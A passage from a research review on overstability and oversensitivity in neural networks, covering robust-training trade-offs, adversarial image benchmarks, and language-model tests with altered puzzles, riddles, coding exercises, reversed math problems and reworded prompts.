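| Balanced, combined distances | 27.5% | 33.0% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

Balanced training reduced both errors compared with ordinary training, and with the combined version, RoBERTa's accuracy on unedited MNLI pairs fell only from 87.7% to 87.4%. But it lost most of SAFER's protection against synonyms. On MNLI, synonym attacks succeeded only 3 percentage points less often than after ordinary training.

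The antonym figures are hard to interpret because an antonym does not always change the correct answer. Chen and colleagues say it usually does, but they do not report having people label the edited pairs, so the true overstability rates may be lower than those in the table.

Balanced training could also teach a model to change its answer whenever it sees an antonym. Such a model would do very well on this test but fail the earlier weather example, where the antonym doesn't change the correct answer. The paper includes no antonym swaps that preserve the label, which a fair test would need.

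Wang and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2021. They trained RoBERTa further on ordinary text, using two versions of each passage, one with synonyms and related words and one with antonyms or random words. This raised accuracy over the original RoBERTa by an average of 1.6 points on four contrast sets and by about 0.5 points on four sets with synonym swaps. The gains are small, but people made the contrast sets, which avoids the problem with automatic antonyms.

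### How fundamental the trade-off is

Tramèr and colleagues call the trade-off "fundamental", and they are right in one situation. If a budget includes inputs with a different correct answer, a model that keeps its answer everywhere within that budget must be overstable. This follows from the definitions, so no training method can avoid it. The argument applies much less to methods that do not require the same answer everywhere within a budget.

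The results of A2T, an adversarial training method from 2021, are the clearest evidence that one error can be reduced with little or no increase in the other. On MNLI, A2T lowered the success rate of synonym attacks on RoBERTa by 11 points, while the rate for antonym attacks rose by only one point. For BERT on QQP, both kinds of attack became less successful. SAFER's effect also varied. On SNLI, it cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 27.5% to 4.2%, while the rate for antonym attacks rose by just 2.2 points. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

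A linear function shows why reducing one error can worsen the other but doesn't have to. Let σ_max and σ_min be the largest and smallest factors by which the function can scale a change to its input. If σ_max is large, some small changes have a large effect, and if σ_min is close to 0, some large changes have almost none. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* that the two values cannot both be close to 1 if their ratio is large. If they are 100 and 1, for example, dividing the whole function by 100 makes them 1 and 0.01, which removes the oversensitivity but makes the function overstable. But as Jacobsen noted in 2019, the two values are independent in general, so a method that lowered only σ_max would leave σ_min at 1.

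Some evidence suggests that robust training can even reduce overstability inside a network. In 2019, Engstrom and others found it hard to construct two images of different things that get nearly the same class scores from a robust network. Jacobsen and colleagues had shown in 2018 that this is easy with ordinary networks when edits can be any size. Tramèr and colleagues discuss the 2019 study and reply that they study final answers and small edits, so both results can be true. For example, one picture may score 9 for "3" and 1 for "8", while another scores 4 for "3" and 3 for "8". The scores differ a lot, but the network answers "3" both times.

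Balasubramanian and colleagues got mixed results when they measured a network's confidence. Their method gradually changes a photograph of, say, a goose toward one of a dog, taking only steps that keep the network confident that it sees a goose. With both ordinary and robust networks, the image could be changed almost all the way to the dog. But by a standard measure of visual similarity, the final images for robust networks were farther from the dog (0.057 compared with 0.002 for ResNet-50, and 0.219 compared with 0.024 for DeiT-S).

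They then blended each starting photograph with pairs of such end points. Average confidence in the original class was higher for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one (0.83 versus 0.56), but lower for the robust DeiT-S than for the ordinary one (0.59 versus 0.68). The ResNet-50 result suggests more overstability after robust training, but it is weaker evidence than the digit study because it is often unclear what a blend of a goose and two other pictures should count as.

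Some models do better than others on both errors. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that score how well a caption fits a picture. Some CLIP-style models gave paraphrases similar scores and clearly preferred the right caption to one with a changed meaning. The SigLIP models were worse at both, and their choices between the right caption and the changed one were close to chance. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of robust training. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that defending against one class of attacks "sometimes" increases vulnerability to others, and that results depend heavily on the distance and the budget.

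### Photographs at larger budgets

Tramèr and colleagues expected the problem seen with digits to appear with photographs too, once researchers could train strongly robust photograph classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the standard limit on perturbations is 8/255 per pixel, a change researchers generally consider invisible.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* doubled that budget to 16/255, where some altered pictures begin to resemble another class. A frog may look partly like a deer, for instance, but ordinary adversarial training still teaches the model to label it "frog". With one common method, training at the larger budget reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81.1% to 64.9%.

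The paper proposes training the network differently on the two kinds of change. When a change should preserve the class, the network is trained to keep its answer. To find such changes, the attack includes a penalty for altering how the picture looks, as measured by the internal features of a copy of the network whose weights are a running average over the training so far. When a change may alter the class, the training target mixes the network's answer to the original with its answer to a more strongly altered version, so the network's answer may shift partway. Compared with a leading method, this raised accuracy under class-preserving attacks at 16/255 from 30.9% to 35.3%, with no loss on unaltered pictures. The evaluation covers only oversensitivity, so it does not show whether the network also recognised pictures whose class had changed.

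By 2024, the standard budget for altering pictures had proved too large for some of them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 altered test pictures, out of 10,000, that fooled the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier of the time. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to label them. For 727 pictures, too few of these judges recognised the original class for it to count as visible. In 39% of those, or about 280 pictures, most of the people chose the same class as the classifier. The benchmark counted the classifier's new answer as wrong even if the altered picture clearly showed a different object.

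People would have scored about 90% on the full set of altered pictures, assuming they could recognize all the ones the classifier got right. The researchers forecast that a classifier with unlimited computing power could also reach about 90%. A classifier that scored much higher would have to be overstable, giving the old label to some pictures in which people no longer see the old object. The best classifier scored 73.7%, still well below that level. The paper recommends removing the 727 pictures from the benchmark, which raises the classifier's score to 79.5%. This would stop the benchmark from rewarding overstability on those pictures, but it would also discard the ones that could be used to test for it.

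## Large language models given reworded and altered problems, 2025–2026

Most of the models described so far did a single job, such as marking essays or naming digits. Large language models accept almost any question, so researchers can both reword and alter the same problem and compare the responses. Ismailov and Asanova did this in July 2025 with 50 programming exercises. Other researchers have altered well-known puzzles to see whether models repeat a memorized answer, or reworded prompts to see whether the answer changes when it should not.

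### Coding problems with words deleted or flipped

The exercises came from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Each has a set of tests that a correct program passes. Ismailov and Asanova edited the descriptions in three ways, making up to ten edits of the same kind one after another:

- Deletion removes a tenth of the words at a time. The model should either cope or ask what is missing.
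- A flip swaps one word so that the task changes, for example "max" for "min".
- Jargon puts an obscure technical term in place of an ordinary word, for example "graphemes" in place of "characters". It is often unclear whether this should change the program.

Each exercise also specifies a name for the function the model writes. A name like "countSegments" reveals much of the task, so the researchers repeated the tests with the neutral name "solved".

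GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash took all the tests. To save money, three models that reason before answering (o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on, and Gemini 2.5 Pro) took only the flip and jargon tests with the neutral name. Altogether, the models wrote 11,853 programs, which the researchers ran against the *original* tests. They took a pass to mean that the model had fallen back on the original exercise, and a failure to mean that it had reacted to the edit:

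| Edit | Passed, original function name | Passed, neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, after losing a reported 90% of the prompt | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Flip | 46% | 34% |

The models failed 8–15% of the exercises even without any edit, so deletion caused few additional failures as long as they could see the function name. But the name and the remaining words may have been enough to identify the exercise, which would make the usual program a sensible guess. The models also had to return code, so they could not ask a question. As with input reduction, it is hard to say what the right answer would have been.

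The 90% figure is also doubtful. According to the method description, each step deleted a tenth of the *remaining* words, so ten steps leave 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the text.

### What a failed test means

The flip is the better test of overstability because it is meant to make a different program correct. Only 54% of the programs reacted to it by the researchers' measure. That measure has several weaknesses, which Ismailov and Asanova partly acknowledge.

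A program can fail the original tests because it solves the new problem or because it is broken. Before any edit, 8–15% of the programs already failed, so the flips lowered the pass rate by only about 39 to 46 points. Nobody checked how many of the failing programs solved the new problem.

A pass can also be correct. The old tests may happen to suit the new problem, and successive flips can cancel each other out. Suppose an exercise begins with the first of these instructions:

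1. "Return true if the number is even."
2. "Return false if the number is even."
3. "Return false if the number is odd."

Two flips return the instruction to its original meaning, so a model that then passes the original tests has made no error. The researchers stopped a run when a flip repeated an earlier description, but this check would miss a description that restores the original meaning in new words.

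Claude Sonnet 4 chose the words to flip. The prompt required a one-word change that would make the old solution fail, but did not specify reversing a word like "max", so some of the changes may have had a smaller effect than intended. Given the many possible errors, the true rate of overstability could be higher or lower than 46%.

The paper's abstract describes the reasoning models as less sensitive to flips than the others, but the difference was 1.6 percentage points and not statistically significant. The 4-point difference for jargon was significant, but jargon is the edit with the least certain right answer. For example, one exercise asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. When "characters" became "phonemes" or "morphemes", all six models still split the text at the spaces, which may well be the best reading of an odd request.

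### Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, avoided some of these problems by having people write the altered versions and their answers. For their test, RoR-Bench, released in April 2025, seventeen people collected simple puzzles in Chinese from the internet, mostly brain teasers and school problems that leading models could already solve. They then changed as few words as possible so that each puzzle needed a completely different solution. They could not change only the numbers, and each new puzzle had to have one reasonable answer. Six moderators checked the results.

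In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

The collection has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with pictures. On the text problems, the models scored on average 52 percentage points lower after the change. The table gives the scores of five of them, with and without an extra instruction:

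| Model | Original | Altered | Original, with instruction | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 72.4 | 35.4 |

Yan and colleagues tested whether the models had mistaken the change for a typing error by telling them that the problem contained no mistakes and that they should follow its literal meaning. People do make mistakes in prompts, so silently correcting "opposite directions" to "towards each other" might be an attempt to help. The instruction raised scores on the altered problems by only about five points on average, so mistaking the change for a typo explains a small part of the drop. It may explain more for o1, which gained 11 points.

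The instruction, meant as a remedy for overstability, made Gemini 2.0 Pro do much worse on the original problems, including some it had answered correctly without the instruction. Models given this instruction sometimes became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for instance, they questioned the definition of "fair" and declined to answer.

The researchers also tested worked examples on the nine models they selected as most representative. Showing a model the original problem and its solution before the altered one raised the score on the altered version by 5 points on average, or by 12.5 points when combined with the instruction. Showing five other altered problems with their solutions raised it by 10 points. The highest score among the nine was 49.4, by o1, still far below its score on the original problems.

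The 32 problems without a solution were the hardest. No model recognised more than 15% of them as unsolvable, and DeepSeek-R1 recognised 3%. With the instruction and one example of an unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 improved from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11%.

These scores count every wrong answer, including those that differ from the original problem's answer, so they overstate overstability to some extent. The collection also favours the original problems, because the researchers picked ones that models tended to get right. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

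### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models and compared them with people. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so no trick is needed to explain it.

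| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with reasoning switched off. All did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped the least. In 90.8% of their mistakes on these riddles, the models supplied a clever reinterpretation that the question did not need.

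Yan and colleagues had considered the objection that brain teasers trick people too. The human scores here rule it out, because people struggled with the real riddles but found the altered ones easier, as one would expect of questions with a literal answer.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (June 2026) gives another example, based on the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining one. When the problem was changed so that staying was correct, several models still recommended switching. The researchers left this case out of their averages because the altered problem also required a different kind of thinking, making the comparison unfair.

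### Turning a mathematics problem around

A wrong answer to an altered problem could have many causes, but one that matches the *old* answer is more telling. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, counted such answers in May 2026. Their method turns a problem around so that its old answer becomes one of the given facts. A made-up example shows how:

| | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
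| Original | Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils. How many pencils does she have? | 24 |
| Reversed | Ana buys some boxes of 6 pencils and has 24 pencils. How many boxes did she buy? | 4 |

A program hides one number in the original problem, adds the old answer as a fact, and asks for the hidden number. Gemini 3 Flash rewrites the result as a natural question. The model then solves the new problem and checks that it has only one answer, that this answer equals the hidden number, and that the text does not give it away.

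Zhao and colleagues tested 20 models with downloadable weights, from families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They call it "answer anchoring" when a model gives the old answer to the reversed problem, as if it replied "24" to the question about boxes. This was rare:

| Source of the problems | Year | Old answer repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 2021 | 1.4% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 2021 | 2.9% |
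| MGSM, school arithmetic in several languages | 2022 | 1.8% |
| AIME, a US mathematics competition | 2024 | 1.1% |
| AIME | 2025 | 0.4% |
| AgentCoMa, arithmetic with common sense | 2026 | 0.2% |

The rates are lower for newer problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because models have had more chance to see the older problems and their answers during training. They call the evidence for memorisation suggestive rather than conclusive.

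This caution is warranted because the old answer appears in the reversed problem, so a model can copy it from the prompt without having memorized it. The sources also differ in how easily their answers can be guessed, as well as in age. Answers to school arithmetic problems are often small whole numbers, which a model can guess by chance, while AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

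A cruder version of the method gave the highest rate, 5.7% on GSM8K. It skipped the rewriting and left the original question in the prompt next to the new one, so some models may have answered the original. The rate was 1.8% on GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test that mainly changes the numbers and wording and does not reverse the problem, compared with 1.4% on properly reversed GSM8K problems.

One reply does seem to show a pull towards the old answer, which was 20. The correct answer to the reversed problem was −1, and the model calculated it as 100 − 101. It then wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative and gave 100 − |−1| = 20. But 20 should also have been in the prompt, so even this reply does not prove that the model had memorized the old answer.

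Reversing the problems did not make them harder overall. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-32B's score rose from 4.6% to 36.8%, while that of DeepSeek-R1-32B (a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers) fell from 41.8% to 28.9%. The results probably differ from those on RoR-Bench because the question in a reversed problem is visibly different, whereas the RoR-Bench puzzles look almost exactly like the originals.

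The reversed problems may also be useful for training. Zhao and colleagues trained four small models on 1,000 GSM8K problems plus their reversed versions. In 17 of 24 comparisons, this worked better than training on the same 1,000 problems twice, though most of the gains were small.

### How much memory explains

Memorisation is a natural explanation for overstability. If a model has stored a link between a famous question and its answer, a slightly altered question may trigger the same answer. If so, models should fail most often on altered versions of the problems they have memorised best.

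To test for memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, so they had almost certainly seen them before. The better a model remembered a riddle, the higher its odds of solving it (odds ratio 1.43) and the lower its odds of solving the altered version (odds ratio 0.76).

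The finding that well-remembered riddles caused more trouble when altered is the best evidence for memorisation among these studies. All the altered questions look like riddles, so a general habit of expecting a trick would not explain the difference. The finding is still a correlation, and famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as how natural they sound without the trick.

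Models can produce stored answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (September 2026) tested three cheaper models on 992 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Some of the programs the models wrote did no calculation and just returned a fixed number. That number was correct 44.3% of the time for the first 100 problems, which are the oldest and best known, but only 0.1% of the time from problem 401 onwards. The early problems are also easier, so the models may have worked out some of the answers before writing the program.

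Stored facts can also conflict with the prompt. If a prompt states that London is the capital of Poland and then asks for Poland's capital, a model can answer London, from the prompt, or Warsaw, from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026) found that, across 31 models, the memorised answer tended to be favoured more in larger models and for better-known subjects, with large differences between model families.

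Instead of memorising a particular answer, a model may have learned that puzzles usually have a trick, or that school problems usually have a solution. It would then fail even on altered versions of problems it had never seen. *Memory vs. Context?* does not address such habits, and *Load-Bearing Context* (August 2026) could not separate them from memory. It deleted necessary examples from 53 linguistics puzzles and found answers that could not have come from the remaining text. The models may have memorised the published solutions or guessed from what they had learned about widely spoken languages. The paper suggests using newly written puzzles to distinguish these explanations.

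### New problems with no solution, October 2026

In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) used newly generated engineering problems, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Each problem gave a load on a steel beam or a speed for a spinning disk, slightly below or above the limit at which the beam collapses or the disk bursts. The models were asked for quantities such as the bending moment left after unloading. Above the limit, at least one of these quantities does not exist. The models had to mark each reply as "solved" or "cannot solve".

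The researchers tested 12 models in October 2026. The main results for seven of them were:

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Possible designs rejected (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
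| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 |

Of the top three models, GPT-6 Astra missed one of 70 impossible designs and the other two missed none. The 70 include a further 32 designs, some only 0.01% above the limit. All three models also accepted every design that was possible. GPT-6 Luna rejected almost half of the possible designs, so its 19 rejected beams are weaker evidence that it can recognize impossible ones.

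Claude Opus 5 accepted beams carrying 30% more than their collapse load, although it calculated that load almost perfectly when asked for it separately. Yang and Wang examined 74 replies in which Opus 5, Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.8 Flash had accepted an impossible design. Of these, 27, all from the two Opus models, stated or showed that the limit had been exceeded but still ended with "solved". Another 29 gave answers that fitted a different problem, for example one with a stronger beam. The remaining 18 showed no sign that the model had checked the limit.

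*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), also from October, found the same kind of contradiction in a test with 30 pairs of consistent and flawed problems.

The answer format contributed to the errors. The beam problems asked for four quantities, three of which still had a value above the limit, but required a single label for all four. When Yang and Wang asked Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash only whether a new design was feasible, both models judged every design correctly, including some impossible ones they had accepted when asked for a full answer.

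These are not strictly cases of overstability, because the possible and impossible designs were separate problems, not edited versions of each other. But they make it harder to attribute all such failures to memory, since Opus 5 had no stored answer to recall. It seems to have answered the request as written, much as the 2025 models produced solutions to unsolvable puzzles.

### Prompts that leave out the instructions

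Research on prompt wording tests for oversensitivity and often finds it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a review from October 2026, cites a 2024 study that found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in things like spacing and capital letters. That is the most extreme case, and it comes from models that are now old.

Some of this sensitivity comes from prompts that never say what the model should do. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, showed this in February 2026. A minimal prompt might consist of a film review followed by the word "Sentiment:". A fuller one asks the model to determine the sentiment and lists "positive" and "negative" as the possible answers. The researchers wrote ten prompts of each kind and compared the models' accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B,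 a small model from 2024, two of the results were:

| Task | Minimal prompts | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 69.2% ± 7.3 | 85.4% ± 4.3 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 43.6% ± 14.4 | 57.0% ± 0.6 |

The number after ± is the standard deviation across the ten prompts, a measure of how much the wording mattered. On MMLU, instructions almost eliminated the effect.

The scores come from comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels as its next word. After a minimal prompt, these probabilities can be tiny because the model is more likely to continue the text in some other way. Choosing the larger of the two is then close to random. Pecher and colleagues examined the models' internal states and found that the missing instructions made little difference until the last layers. The models processed the review in mostly the same way with or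 without the instructions, and the problem arose when they had to produce an answer.

Instructions did not always help. On a set of news articles, all three Llama models had lower and more variable scores with instructions than without. Worked examples were more reliable. Even with minimal prompts, two examples per label raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's score on film reviews from 84.8% ± 4.0 to 95.1% ± 0.4.

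Other results from 2026 support this, with caveats. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, reworded 12,000 instructions ten times each and had another model score the answers from 1 to 100. In their August 2026 results, instructions with higher average scores also had scores that varied less. These instructions often contained specific technical terms or explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". Rewriting vague coding prompts in this style reduced the variation in scores by 40.7%.

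But scores on an instruction cannot vary much when their average is close to 100, which would by itself produce part of this pattern. Some of the rewordings also added ambiguity or long unrelated passages, so not all of them preserved the meaning.

Some sensitivity to wording remains even when questions are clear. In February 2026, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* reported that replacing words with synonyms lowered the scores of nearly all the models tested on MMLU, SQuAD and a medical test. Changes to sentence structure had less effect. Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU but tended to lose less on the other two tests, so they were not reliably more robust.

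### A bound on how far two prompts can diverge

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain in April 2026 why two prompts with the same meaning can produce different answers. A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers. Let h₀ be this list for one prompt at some layer, and h₁ the list for a reworded version. Let P(y | h) be the probability that the model then gives to the correct next word y. If the two lists are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

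log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ₕ log P(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇ₕ describes how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the list. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a product of two lists can never exceed the product of their lengths, so approximately

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ₕ log P(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the right-hand side is close to zero, rewording the prompt cannot change the answer much. Suppose the two lengths are 0.01 and 70, using a gradient invented for this example. The bound is then 0.7, which allows the probability to double or halve (e⁰·⁷ ≈ 2), so a correct answer with a probability of 40% could fall to 20%.

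Liu and Chu found that language models moved the representations of reworded prompts further apart, whereas an image classifier moved those of same-class pictures closer together over most of its layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the prompts' representations grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank at the same time, but not enough to keep the bound from rising.

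Typing errors moved the lists farthest apart, followed by odd spacing and punctuation, then paraphrases. A typing error can break a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments, while a paraphrase with a few synonyms leaves most words unchanged.

A high bound allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. Where the approximation is accurate, higher bounds in later layers don't matter, because every layer leads to the same final output and the smallest bound therefore limits the change. The approximation itself is doubtful when two lists are 70 units apart.

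The experiments nevertheless offer some support. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When the researchers forced the two lists to be equal at one layer, sensitivity fell. The largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters, and none was among the leading models of 2026.

### Wording tests on the models of late 2026

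Recent tests of rewording have given mixed results. In October 2026, Tran published examples in which a doubled space or a typing error changed a model's answer, although a second model classified the meaning as unchanged. The examples are few and were selected, so they do not show how often this happens.

*AlienBench* (2026) tested several leading models in November 2026 by asking them to invent a creature from another planet and scoring how unusual it was. The researchers worded the request in six ways, some of which used words such as "organism" or "picture". Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 depending on the wording, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Each model gave only ten responses to each reworded prompt, so chance probably accounts for some of the spread. The task also has no correct answer, so a different response to a different wording is not necessarily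 an error.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) found that rewording prompts had no reliable effect on how often four models chose to deal first with a problem involving a living being rather than one that didn't. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts, and 262 remained after two other models checked that the meaning had stayed the same. The researchers read 50 of these and found no changes in meaning. The finding about wording concerns the overall rate, so individual choices may still have changed in both directions.
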